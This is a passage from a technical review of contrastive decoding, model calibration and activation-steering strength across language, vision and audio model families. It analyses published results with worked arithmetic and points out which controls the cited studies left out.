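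Hu and colleagues also ran a suitable control for timing. Their detector switched the contrast on at about 70% of steps, so they tried switching it on at a random 70%. On 100 images, averaged over the five methods, hallucinations appeared in 36.9% of captions with random timing and 32.4% with the detector, so timing matters. Constant contrast gave 36.4%, and ordinary sampling with no contrast gave 37.0%. The paper doesn't test switching to greedy decoding at the steps the detector picks, which would show whether the contrast is needed at all. It has no greedy baseline either, but it includes beam search, which looks for a probable whole sentence. On Qwen3-VL, beam search put a hallucination in 30.8% of COCO captions, about the same as the 29.0 to 31.8% with the detector, although a smaller share of all the objects mentioned were hallucinated with the detector.

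Results in *Towards Robust Multimodal Learning in the Open World* (2025) contradict Yin and colleagues more directly. The paper compared VCD and ICD with ordinary decoding on POPE, using greedy decoding throughout. Both methods improved accuracy on the adversarial questions and slightly lowered it on the random ones. In Yin and colleagues' tests, VCD had the opposite effect on LLaVA on COCO. A shift toward "Yes" doesn't easily explain this pattern, because it should lower accuracy most on adversarial questions, where the model is close to answering "Yes" for more of the absent objects.

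In *Decoupling Contrastive Decoding*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) propose a method that keeps the idea of contrast but drops the noisy image. They argue that hand-made distortions may be a poor copy of real hallucinations. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, still describes contrastive decoding as effective against object hallucination.

### Text-only contrastive decoding

The criticism applies only partly to contrastive decoding in text-only models. O'Brien and Lewis compared their method with greedy decoding, so the plausibility constraint can't explain their gains on GSM8K. A push toward one favored answer can't explain them either, because the answers to these math problems are numbers that vary from problem to problem.

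A smaller language model is also a different kind of amateur from a model with a damaged image. Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding*, show that subtracting it amounts to guessing what a larger model would say. If each token's logit changes in a straight line with the logarithm of model size, contrast at strength $\beta$ gives exactly the logits of a hypothetical model of size

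$$S = S_e \left(\frac{S_e}{S_a}\right)^{\beta},$$

where $S_e$ and $S_a$ are the sizes of expert and amateur. For Pythia models with 6.9 billion and 70 million parameters, $\beta = 0.5$ corresponds to a model of about 69 billion parameters. This gives the contrast a reason to work that has nothing to do with answer bias, as long as the straight-line assumption holds for the task.

Where it doesn't hold, the method can reject an obvious answer. In Chang and colleagues' example, "bees" fits the clues and both models give it a high probability, but only the larger one also gives "invertebrates" a substantial probability. Suppose the expert's logits are 5 for "bees" and 4 for "invertebrates", and the amateur's are 5 and 1. At $\beta = 0.5$ the contrasted scores are 5 and 5.5, so the method picks "invertebrates", the worse answer. The plausibility constraint doesn't prevent this, because "invertebrates"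 is probable enough to pass.

Chang and colleagues also point out that an amateur trained on different text biases the output in the opposite direction from its own bias. If the amateur mentions one of two politicians much more often than the expert does, the contrast favors the other. The same arithmetic produces the push toward "Yes". Text-only methods therefore have a separate reason to vary between families, because the result depends on how closely the available small model matches the large one.

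At least one text-only use of contrastive decoding is meant only to correct a bias. *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) studies models that grade text, whose grades shift with the scale they are given. Models from the same family have similar biases of this kind, so subtracting one model's scores from another's cancels much of the bias. This is a legitimate use of contrast, but it requires a second model with the same bias.

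Text-only studies need the same controls. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) includes them. Adding model-written text to the training data raised a grammar score from 71.0 to 72.1 without any contrast, so only a gain above 72.1 could be due to the contrast. In *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, Tao and Agrawal separately count the answers that were right before a model received extra text and wrong afterwards, and their method falls back on ordinary decoding when the text adds nothing. For text benchmarks with "Yes" or "No" answers, the most useful control to add would be Bendre and colleagues' fixed number, which takes almost no effort to try.

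## Confidence and types of error as predictors of benefit

Pushing a model toward "Yes" by a fixed amount helps if the model says "Yes" too rarely and hurts if it says "Yes" too often. More generally, an intervention's benefit may depend on which mistakes the model was already making. Lin and colleagues examined this idea when they compared Qwen2.5-Omni, DeSTA2.5-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3, three models that answer questions about recordings.

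### Four contrastive methods on three audio models

In all three models, the no-audio, noisy-audio and "ignore audio" methods used a contrast strength of $\beta = 1$. For DoLa, the team subtracted the early layer's logits from the final layer's once. The baseline was greedy decoding, so a shift from sampling toward greedy decoding can't explain any gains.

SAKURA tests whether a model recognizes animals, emotions, a speaker's gender and languages. MMAU and MMAR require more reasoning about speech, sounds and music. These are the average scores in percent:

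| Model | Benchmark | Greedy | No audio | Noisy audio | "Ignore audio" | DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | SAKURA | 69.6 | 82.7 | 77.6 | 76.6 | 76.4 |
| | MMAU | 67.8 | 71.6 | 70.4 | 64.6 | 69.1 |
| | MMAR | 45.1 | 54.3 | 53.1 | 39.8 | 51.6 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | SAKURA | 75.0 | 76.1 | 78.1 | 73.7 | 70.9 |
| | MMAU | 62.1 | 59.2 | 64.1 | 63.0 | 59.7 |
| | MMAR | 48.1 | 46.2 | 49.0 | 48.1 | 47.2 |
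| Audio Flamingo 3 | SAKURA | 74.2 | 76.8 | 76.3 | 73.0 | 67.4 |
| | MMAU | 75.0 | 73.9 | 72.8 | 72.1 | 70.8 |
| | MMAR | 60.8 | 61.0 | 60.0 | 58.3 | 54.9 |

The no-audio contrast raised Qwen2.5-Omni's SAKURA score by 13 points, but it raised Audio Flamingo 3's by less than 3 and lowered that model's MMAU score. Audio Flamingo 3 uses Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B as its language model, so sharing a language-model family with Qwen2.5-Omni did not give it the same benefit.

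Two of the four SAKURA tasks account for nearly all of Qwen's gain. Its emotion score rose from 22.6% to 52.0%, and its gender score from 67.2% to 88.0%. Even the improved emotion score was lower than what the other two models achieved without any contrast (55.4% and 61.0%). Much of the gain therefore came from correcting an unusual weakness.

### Four types of error

To identify the weakness, Lin and colleagues had GPT-4o sort every wrong answer into one of four types. The model might claim there is no audio, guess or refuse, back a wrong answer with specific evidence, or simply assert one. They then measured how often contrastive decoding corrected each type, averaging the no-audio and noisy-audio methods. Each cell gives the type's share of the model's errors, followed by the share of those errors that contrastive decoding corrected.

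| Error type | Qwen2.5-Omni | DeSTA2.5-Audio | Audio Flamingo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims there is no audio | 30.2%, corrected 41.2% | under 5% | under 1% |
| Guesses or refuses | 35.6%, corrected 34.2% | under 5% | under 1% |
| Gives evidence for a wrong answer | corrected 22.8% | 80.5%, corrected 18.3% | under 1% |
| Asserts a wrong answer | corrected 19.1% | 10–20%, corrected 23.7% | 99.5%, corrected 17.6% |

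Qwen's two remaining types make up the other 34.2% of its errors. When a model committed to a wrong answer, with or without evidence, contrastive decoding corrected about a fifth of the cases, a rate that was similar in all three models. Qwen benefited more because two-thirds of its errors were of the kinds that contrastive decoding corrects more easily.

### Errors corrected minus right answers lost

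Correction rates alone leave out the right answers that the contrast spoils. If $A$ is accuracy before the intervention, $C$ the share of wrong answers corrected and $R$ the share of right answers retained, then

$$\Delta A = (1-A)\,C - A\,(1-R).$$

Lin and colleagues report retention rates of 94.4% for Qwen, 91.1% for DeSTA and 93.8% for Audio Flamingo. They describe the losses as limited, but most answers were right to begin with, so a small rate of loss applies to a large number. For every 1,000 questions across the three benchmarks, the sum comes out roughly like this:

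| Model | Wrong at first | Corrected | Right at first | Lost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 370 | 118 | 630 | 35 | +83 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 350 | 67 | 650 | 58 | +9 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 290 | 51 | 710 | 44 | +7 |

The benchmark scores give nearly the same net changes: 8.2, 0.8 and 0.7 percentage points. In DeSTA and Audio Flamingo, contrastive decoding corrected a fair number of errors but introduced almost as many. It changed more than a tenth of the outcomes in DeSTA, but a developer who looked only at the overall score might conclude that it had done almost nothing.

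The mix of errors explains about half of Qwen's gain. If all 370 of its errors had been wrong answers it committed to, and it had corrected them at its own rate of about 21%, the net gain would have been about 42 answers instead of 83. The other half comes from Qwen having more errors to correct and losing fewer right answers.

Setting $\Delta A$ to zero gives the accuracy above which the intervention does more harm than good, $C/(C + 1 - R)$. This is about 85% for Qwen, 74% for Audio Flamingo and 68% for DeSTA. Audio Flamingo's MMAU score started above its threshold, at 75.0%, and fell. But these thresholds are averages, and on SAKURA's language task Audio Flamingo started at 93.2% and still gained 2 to 3 points.

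### Why hesitant answers change most

The amateur that hears no recording tends to open with "Hmm" or "Sorry". Subtracting its logits makes those openings less likely, so the effect should be largest on answers that begin that way. Lin and colleagues checked this on Qwen by looking at the first token of each wrong answer:

| Error type | Amateur's probability for that token | Token changed | Corrected if it changed | Corrected if it didn't |
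|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims there is no audio | 0.66 | 91.5% | 56.0% | 10.5% |
| Guesses or refuses | 0.61 | 86.5% | 43.3% | 22.5% |
| Gives evidence for a wrong answer | 0.40 | 82.0% | 23.6% | 22.6% |
| Asserts a wrong answer | 0.16 | 56.2% | 24.6% | 14.1% |

Changing the first word of the model's response often led to a right answer when the original response was that it heard nothing. The change made almost no difference when the original response included evidence for a wrong answer, presumably because the mistake came later.

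This fits the explanation well, but it leaves open whether the contrast helped Qwen use the audio. A model that stops refusing and picks an option will sometimes be right by chance, especially when there are few options. Contrastive decoding corrected 70.7% of Qwen's "no audio" errors on gender but only 32.5% on emotion. Gender questions usually have two plausible answers, so chance could explain part of that difference. DoLa also raised Qwen's gender score by 19 points, even though its amateur has access to the recording.

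Lin and colleagues didn't run the obvious control, which is to lower the logits of "Hmm" and "Sorry" by a fixed amount at the first token, with no amateur. It would serve the same purpose as the constant that Bendre and colleagues added to "Yes". If this control matched the no-audio contrast, the gain would come from stopping the refusals.

The error types are also an unreliable guide to confidence. GPT-4o sorted the answers by their wording, and a model that is very unsure between B and C can still write "The answer is C." Nearly all of Audio Flamingo's errors were bare assertions, which may mean only that it gives short answers. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4o's labels reasonably well (93.5% of the time for Audio Flamingo), but this supports only how GPT-4o classified the wording, not any conclusion about the model's uncertainty. The study did not measure confidence calibration.

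### How confidence changes what the contrast can do

A confident expert can leave the contrast nothing to choose between. With a plausibility cutoff of $c$ times the top token's probability $p_1$, no rival can pass if

$$1 - p_1 < c\,p_1, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p_1 > \frac{1}{1+c}.$$

At the usual $c = 0.1$, the contrast can't change anything once the top token's probability exceeds about 0.91, however strong the contrast is. If the top token has a probability of 0.40, every token with a probability of at least 0.04 remains eligible, and there can be as many as 15 besides the top one.

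Getting past the cutoff isn't enough for a rival to win. Let $m_e$ be the expert's logit for its top token minus its logit for the rival, and $m_a$ the same difference in the amateur. The contrast changes that difference to $(1+\beta)m_e - \beta m_a$, so the rival overtakes the top token only if

$$m_a > \frac{1+\beta}{\beta}\,m_e.$$

At $\beta = 1$, B scores higher than A only if the amateur's difference is more than twice the expert's, which means the amateur's probability ratio must exceed the square of the expert's. If the expert assigns A twice the probability of B, the amateur must assign A more than four times the probability of B. If the expert's ratio is 8, the amateur's must exceed 64.

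Greater confidence doesn't always make a model respond less to contrastive decoding. It would if only the expert became more confident, but when expert and amateur are two runs of the same model, both may become more confident. If every logit in both runs doubles, both sides of the inequality double too, so greedy decoding makes the same choice as before unless the constraint changes which tokens are allowed.

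For example, suppose an expert assigns A, B and C probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and an amateur assigns them 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10. At $\beta = 1$, B wins. Doubling all the logits raises the expert's probability for A to 0.78 and lowers B's to 0.20, but B still wins. Quadrupling the original logits changes the expert's probabilities to 0.94 for A and 0.06 for B. This puts B below the cutoff of 0.094, so A wins. Without the constraint, B would win in all three cases.

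Lin and colleagues applied the constraint to the noisy-audio and DoLa methods but not to the no-audio method. A uniform difference in confidence therefore can't explain why the no-audio contrast helped Qwen more than the other models. The effect of that contrast depends on how removing the recording changes the model's preferences.

When the amateur is a separate, smaller model, the two models' relative confidence matters even without a constraint. Li and colleagues adjusted for this by dividing the amateur's logits by a temperature of 0.5 for GPT-2 and 1.0 for OPT. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the logits and makes the amateur more confident. Chang and colleagues note that logits span different ranges in different families and that the best amateur temperature depends on the task. Copying an amateur temperature from one family to another can therefore change the strength of the contrast.

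### One uncertainty threshold, several doses

Some newer methods intervene only when the model is unsure. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when one token has all the probability and 0.69 when two tokens have half each. *Less is More* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the model's normal logits with its logits after the words "OUTPUT ERROR", but only at tokens whose entropy exceeds a threshold. Its default strength is equivalent to $\beta = 0.5$. Lin and colleagues' "ignore audio" method adapts this one.

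The same threshold produced very different amounts of intervention:

| Model | Tokens above 0.1 | Tokens above 1.0 | Tokens above 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 31.4% | 12.7% | 3.6% |
| Ling-mini-2.0 | 28.2% | 4.5% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.5% | 9.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 48.6% | 10.3% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.1% | 13.1% | 0.7% |

At a threshold of 0.1, the method intervened more often in Qwen3-8B than in DeepSeek-R1-7B. At 2.0, it intervened nine times as often in DeepSeek-R1-7B as in Qwen3-8B. Using the same threshold for both models to make a test fair can therefore result in different rates of intervention.

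*Entropy-Gated Latent Recursion* (2026) avoids this by setting the threshold separately for each model and dataset, aiming to intervene at about 5% of tokens. *Thinking by Subtraction* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares each token's confidence with that of recent tokens in the same answer, and reports accuracy gains of about 3 to 5 points on competition mathematics for Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. However, its baselines all use sampling, and the paper explains that the subtraction sharpens uncertain predictions, so a lower sampling temperature might have achieved part of the gain.

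In Yang and colleagues' main tests, which use greedy decoding, the largest gain was on a set of graduate-level science questions, where DeepSeek-R1-7B had scored only 29.3% because it often fell into repetition. With the intervention at a threshold of 0.5, it scored 51.5%. Qwen3-32B's average over all benchmarks was already 88.7% and rose by at most one point. As with Qwen2.5-Omni's missing-audio replies, the method helped most where the model had an obvious failure that a different next token could interrupt.

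### A sharp model can be well or badly calibrated

Sharpness, the amount of probability a model puts on its top choice, is separate from calibration. Two models could both give their top answer a probability of 0.95 on every question, yet one could be right 95% of the time and perfectly calibrated, while the other is right 60% of the time and badly overconfident. At $c = 0.1$, the constraint blocks every rival answer in both models, so contrastive decoding can't change any of their answers. This protects the first model's many right answers and preserves only a few errors, but it leaves the second model wrong on 40% of the questions.

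Temperature scaling, a standard way of correcting overconfidence, divides all of a model's logits by one number. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) points out that this changes the probabilities but not the top answer or the accuracy. Together with the argument about doubled logits, this means that two models can differ in calibration and still give identical answers under greedy contrastive decoding, as long as the amateur is a second run of the same model and there is no constraint. Poor calibration alone therefore can't explain why such a method fails.

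### Calibration across families

Models do differ widely in calibration, and most of the difference seems to arise in post-training. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six models on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. They used expected calibration error, which sorts answers into bands $B_m$ by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

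$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

The table gives the error in percentage points for the base model and for the instruction-tuned model in its usual chat format, where zero is perfect.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 13.7 |
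| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3 | 24.5 |

The base models differ by at most about 6 points, while the instruction-tuned ones differ by up to 31. Accuracy rose in all six. On average, the training accounted for 13 of the 16 points of added error and the chat format for the rest. Error increased more for the smaller model in each pair, so size matters as well as family. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes part of the problem to benchmarks that score both "I don't know" and a wrong answer as zero, which rewards confident guessing.

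The choice of questions can affect calibration more than the choice of model. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured calibration on five sets of questions, four of which required free-form answers. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had a calibration error of 10.7 points on MMLU and 52.6 on SQuAD, a reading-based question set. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was the worst calibrated of the three models on all five sets, but whether Llama or Olmo2-7B-Instruct was better calibrated depended on the set. Post-training doesn't always produce overconfidence. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), instruction-tuned models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on another set of mathematics problems.

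Even for one model and one benchmark, the result depends on how confidence is measured. For the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found an error of 11 points when they took confidence from the answer probabilities and 41 points when they asked the model for a percentage. Contrastive decoding works on token probabilities, so a model's stated confidence is a poor substitute for them when predicting the method's effect.

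### Choosing the right kind of action

*Calibration is the Bottleneck* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that use software tools, uses "calibration" in a different sense, to mean choosing correctly among calling a tool, asking for missing information, refusing, and asking for confirmation. When the user had left out a required detail, Qwen3-8B asked for it 84% of the time and Hammer-2.1-7B 0.5% of the time.

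They tested two interventions that edit the conversation instead of the model's logits or activations. When a model stopped without calling a tool, the first deleted that reply, added a record of what the tools had done so far, and had the model try again. The second removed a suspicious tool call and told the model not to call a tool on that turn. The table gives, as percentages, task accuracy for the first intervention and, for the second, the share of conversations with a refusal among those where refusing was right.

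| Model | Accuracy, retry after stopping | Refusals, retry after a suspicious call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 48.5 → 60.0 | 40.0 → 63.5 |
| xLAM-2-8b | 79.0 → 82.0 | 10.0 → 18.0 |
| Hammer-2.1-7B | 24.5 → 26.0 | 0.0 → 0.5 |
| ToolACE-2-8B | 50.0 → 29.0 | 12.5 → 48.5 |
| gpt-5.4 | 57.0 → 56.5 | 65.5 → 89.0 |

With the same retry, Qwen3-8B solved 23 more of the 200 tasks and ToolACE-2-8B solved 42 fewer. ToolACE lost accuracy because the retry produced extra calls that left the system in the wrong state. The choice of action can't explain the difference, because both models already called a tool at some point in at least 99.5% of these conversations, and ToolACE did so in all of them with and without the retry.

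Better choices of action didn't reliably lead to better results, either. The retry after a suspicious call increased refusals but lowered accuracy in 11 of 12 combinations of model and task type, including a sixth model, Watt-Tool-8B. The retry often happened on the wrong turn. When Zhao and colleagues inserted a fixed refusal only on the turn that required one, accuracy rose in 11 of the 12. That version uses the benchmark's labels to find the right turn, and a deployed system would not have them.

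### Calibration as a cause remains untested

No published study appears to have changed a model's calibration and then measured how much another intervention helped. The evidence for the calibration explanation is therefore correlational. It is also weak, because Lin and colleagues compared only three models and classified the models' errors by wording.

Two studies have steered models' confidence, but neither tested whether a model's starting confidence limits other interventions. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) steered a model toward high or low confidence and measured how often it declined to answer. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) steered the confidence that models state in words. In that study, Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence started 15 to 20% higher than Llama's and Mistral's, which left less room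 to raise it. Starting confidence can thus limit a steering vector meant to raise confidence.

Yang and colleagues came closest by varying which tokens their contrast acted on. On competition problems from AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B scored 73.8% without the contrast and 73.3% with it applied at every token. Applying it only to tokens with entropy above 1.5 gave 78.3%, and applying it only to the rest gave 71.7%. AIME has 30 problems and the team ran each eight times, so these scores represent 11 more and 5 fewer correct answers out of 240 than without the contrast. This is modest evidence that the contrast helps more where the model is unsure, but the experiment did not vary the model's calibration.

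One could easily start a direct test by dividing a model's logits by several temperatures in both runs, applying the contrast with and without the constraint, and counting how many wrong answers become right and how many right answers become wrong. Under greedy decoding, the version without the constraint must give the same answers at every temperature, so any change in the constrained version would come from the constraint. To test calibration more broadly, one would have to make a model more confident on some questions than on others, which a single temperature can't do.

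## Measurement audits of steering strength and layer

A steering vector can fail on a new model because the model represents the behavior differently, or because the experimenter set the steering strength too high or too low or chose the wrong layer. Some of the inconsistency between model families could therefore come from how researchers measure and choose these settings.

### Relative strength

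The relative strength of an intervention is the length of the added vector divided by the length of the residual stream:

$$c = \frac{\|\alpha v\|}{\|h\|}.$$

An added vector of length 20 has a relative strength of 0.1 in a model whose residual stream has length 200, and 0.4 in a model whose residual stream has length 50.

The ratio matters because each attention step and MLP receives a rescaled residual stream, so its output depends on the direction of $h + \alpha v$, not its length. If the added vector is perpendicular to the residual stream, a relative strength of 0.1 turns the stream by about 6 degrees, and 0.4 turns it by about 22 degrees.

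The length of the residual stream also varies within a model. *Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that it grows with depth in Gemma-2-2B and that large coefficients do the most damage at early layers. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) reports that the length is fairly uniform across texts in the middle and later layers of Llama and Qwen models but varies much more in Gemma. A fixed multiplier can therefore steer Gemma more strongly on some prompts than on others.

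*Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) used steering coefficients of 8 to 14 on Llama and 200 to 1,200 on Gemma, and attributes the gap mainly to a difference in how the two sets of directions were scaled. But its steering formula divides each direction by its own length, which removes any such difference, so the vectors added to Gemma were longer by the same ratio as the coefficients. A more likely reason for the gap is that Gemma's residual-stream vectors are longer.

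### An audit of 17 models

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, tested how much apparent differences between models depend on the choice of steering strength and layer. They used 17 models from five families (Qwen, Llama, Phi, Mistral and Gemma), ranging from 0.6 to 72 billion parameters.

To steer toward a concept such as Paris, they averaged the residual stream over a few sentences about Paris and subtracted its average over neutral sentences. They added this vector while the model read neutral prompts, and measured how much the log probability of Paris words rose compared with Tokyo words. A concept passed if its own vector favored its words, the paired concept's vector had the opposite effect, and random vectors had neither effect.

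They also ran an uncorrected version with a raw vector, a fixed coefficient and a fixed layer, measuring only the probability of the target's first token. In that version, steering improved steadily from Qwen3-0.6B to Qwen3-14B, as if larger models had acquired a new ability. But the fixed coefficient displaced between 12% and 27% of the residual stream, so steering strength varied 2.25-fold across models, with no clear relation to model size.

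The dose did not rise steadily with model size, so it can't by itself explain a steady rise in the effect. Wu and colleagues attribute the trend to the combination of raw units, the metric and the operating point, and conclude that correcting any one of them removes it. Their evidence directly supports this only for the metric. They tested all four combinations of units (raw or relative) and operating point (fixed or selected), but always with the corrected metric. None showed a statistically clear trend. With raw units and a fixed operating point, the slope was +0.22 per doubling of model size, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to +0.62, which barely includes zero.

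The choice of layer and steering strength made a large difference to the pass rates. The fixed setting added a vector two-thirds of the way up the model, with the same norm as the residual stream. For the alternative, the team tried three layers and five relative strengths, chose the best combination on three-quarters of the concepts, and scored it on the remaining quarter. They repeated this until they had scored every concept.

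| Model | Pass rate, fixed operating point | Pass rate, selected on other concepts | Average effect, selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.50 | 0.71 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.88 | 1.00 | 17.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.25 | 0.79 | 6.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.50 | 0.79 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.25 | 0.75 | 13.1 |

With the fixed operating point, steering seems to fail in larger models, the opposite of the uncorrected result. Neither pattern remains with selected operating points. The two columns of pass rates are not exactly comparable, because the fixed-point rates seem to come from an initial set of 8 concepts and the selected-point rates come from 24. With only 8 concepts, a single concept changes the pass rate by 12.5 points.

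All five models did best at 80% of their depth, the deepest layer in that search. Fixing the layer at that depth would therefore have done no harm within Qwen3, but the best strength varied more from model to model. Raj found that the best layers for steering behaviors in Qwen2.5 were at about two-thirds of the model's depth. One likely reason for the difference is that Wu and colleagues measured the probabilities of particular words, which a vector near the output can change directly. The best layer thus depends on the measurement as well as the model.

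### What the missing trend leaves open

With selected operating points, the effect rose by 0.31 per doubling of model size (confidence interval −0.11 to +0.73). The range from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters spans about 4.5 doublings, so a slope at the top of that interval would add 3.3 to an average effect of about 12. Steerability could therefore still increase moderately with size. Wu and colleagues estimate that ruling out a slope of 0.3 would require three to four times as many concepts or models.

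The reported interval also covers only the uncertainty from the choice of concepts. The effect fell from 17.2 to 6.9 between the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter models, so differences between models add a lot of uncertainty. An ordinary regression on the five averages gives an interval of roughly −3.7 to +4.3. The Qwen3 models also come from separate training runs, so they may differ in more than size.

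Models of similar size from different families are more informative about transfer:

| Model | Average effect | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.0 | 0.83 |
| Ministral-8B | 7.0 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.2 | 0.79 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.0 | 0.96 |

The effect was three times as large in Gemma as in Ministral, even with relative units and an operating point selected separately for each model. But the two models had the same pass rate, so by that measure steering was equally reliable in both. The four models also differed in training as well as family, because the Qwen3 model was a base model and the other three were instruction-tuned.

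### Why stronger steering stops working

Wu and colleagues found that the effect of steering rises with strength, peaks at a low or intermediate value, and then falls. On Llama-3.1-8B, a Paris vector at a relative strength of 0.2 moved a short story to a Parisian street with a view of the Eiffel Tower, but at 0.35 the model just repeated "Parisian".

Using the same raw coefficient on two models can make a steering method seem to work on one and not on the other. Suppose both models break down when steering displaces 0.35 of the residual stream, and a raw coefficient of 1 displaces 0.12 in the first model and 0.27 in the second. A coefficient of 2 then displaces a usable 0.24 in the first model but 0.54 in the second, which ruins its text.

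The story example also points to a weakness in the audit. The lowest strength in its main search was 0.25, already above the strength that gave fluent text on Llama, so the settings that shift word probabilities most may be too strong for actual writing.

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, developed a theory of how steering strength affects the output. They analyzed a much simplified language model with no layers, attention or normalization, in which every context has its own vector and a single matrix converts that vector into logits. Each token belongs to one concept, each context contains tokens from only one concept, and the model has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly. The steering vector is a difference of averages, as in CAA.

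In this model, steering adds $\alpha M(z)$ to the logit of token $z$, apart from a constant that is the same for all tokens. $M(z)$ is the token's average log probability after contexts that show the target concept, minus its average after contexts that do not. If $p(z)$ is the token's original probability, its steered probability is

$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_w p(w)\,e^{\alpha M(w)}}.$$

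A token becomes more likely as long as its $M$ is above the average $M$ of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. But steering keeps raising that average, so most tokens eventually fall below it and become less likely again. In this example, "joyful" and "laughter" belong to the target concept and "table" does not:

| Token | $M$ | $\alpha = 0$ | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 2$ | $\alpha = 3$ |
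|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| joyful | 2 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| laughter | 1 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| table | 0 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

The probability of "laughter" peaks near $\alpha = 0.9$, then falls as "joyful" becomes more likely. The theory's main result is that every token except those with the highest or lowest $M$ has exactly one such peak. The total probability of the target concept keeps rising along an S-shaped curve, here from 0.40 to 0.99. The most useful strengths are in the middle, where the concept is likely but a few words do not yet hold most of the probability.

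Taimeskhanov and colleagues also calculated how steering affects cross-entropy, the average penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability. For small strengths, the increase is

$$\Delta \mathrm{CE}(\alpha) \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2} \sum_j \pi_j\,\mathrm{Var}_j(M),$$

where $\pi_j$ is how often context $j$ occurs and $\mathrm{Var}_j(M)$ is the variance of $M$ over the tokens that may follow it. Doubling a small strength therefore quadruples the damage. That steering does damage at all follows from the assumption that the original model is perfect, so the quadratic shape is the more informative result.

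The team tested these predictions on 11 language models and 12 concepts. Single tokens had the predicted peaks, and cross-entropy rose as predicted around zero strength. The concept's frequency in the models' answers mostly followed an S-shaped curve, with exceptions when punctuation became the most likely next token. At very high strengths, cross-entropy leveled off. The team proved that in a real transformer the logits then depend only on the steering vector, not on the prompt.

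However, the simplified model doesn't fully explain the inverted U in the 17-model audit. In that model, the log probability of a Paris word minus that of a Tokyo word changes by $\alpha\,(M_{\text{Paris}} - M_{\text{Tokyo}})$, which is linear in $\alpha$ and so never turns down. The fall at high strengths must come from the layers and normalization that the theory leaves out, and these differ between families. The theory can therefore predict the general shape of the response but not the best coefficient for a given model.

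Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest finding that coefficient in two steps:

1. Raise the strength until the output clearly breaks down, either because a few tokens take most of the probability or because the answers stop depending on the prompt. This sets the upper limit for the search.
2. Below that limit, choose the strength that makes the concept most common while keeping the increase in cross-entropy within a fixed budget.

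Raj's limit on lost ability works like the second step, but uses benchmark accuracy instead of cross-entropy. Developers would have to repeat both steps for each model. Because the peaks also move from prompt to prompt, no single strength is best for every prompt.

### When scaling by the residual stream overdoses a model

Relative strength can also be a misleading measure of dose, because the residual stream can be much longer than the natural difference a steering vector represents. *FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) steered Qwen2.5-VL-7B as it judged earthquake damage from photographs. The steering vector was the average difference between the model's activations on frightening and neutral scenes. At the layers Zhou used, this difference had a length of 33 to 59, while the residual stream had a length of about 244 to 391. Adding a vector as long as the residual stream would therefore have shifted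 the activations by about seven times the natural difference between the two kinds of scene.

Zhou therefore used the natural difference as the unit. Steering by half a unit, or about 7% of the residual stream, raised the share of unsafe buildings that the model flagged from 27% to 76%. Most of the increase came from the model answering "unsafe" more readily, and it became slightly worse at telling safe buildings from unsafe ones. On the emotion-recognition task used to set the strength, a full unit cut accuracy from 61% to 34%.

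This is an objection to large relative strengths, not to the ratio itself, since a researcher could choose 0.07. But it shows that two reasonable ways to equalize a dose can give different results. In the Qwen3 models, the natural difference for a concept was between 0.12 and 0.27 of the residual stream, so a relative strength of 0.25 is about twice the natural difference in one model and slightly less than it in another. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that equal relative strengths may not have equal effects.

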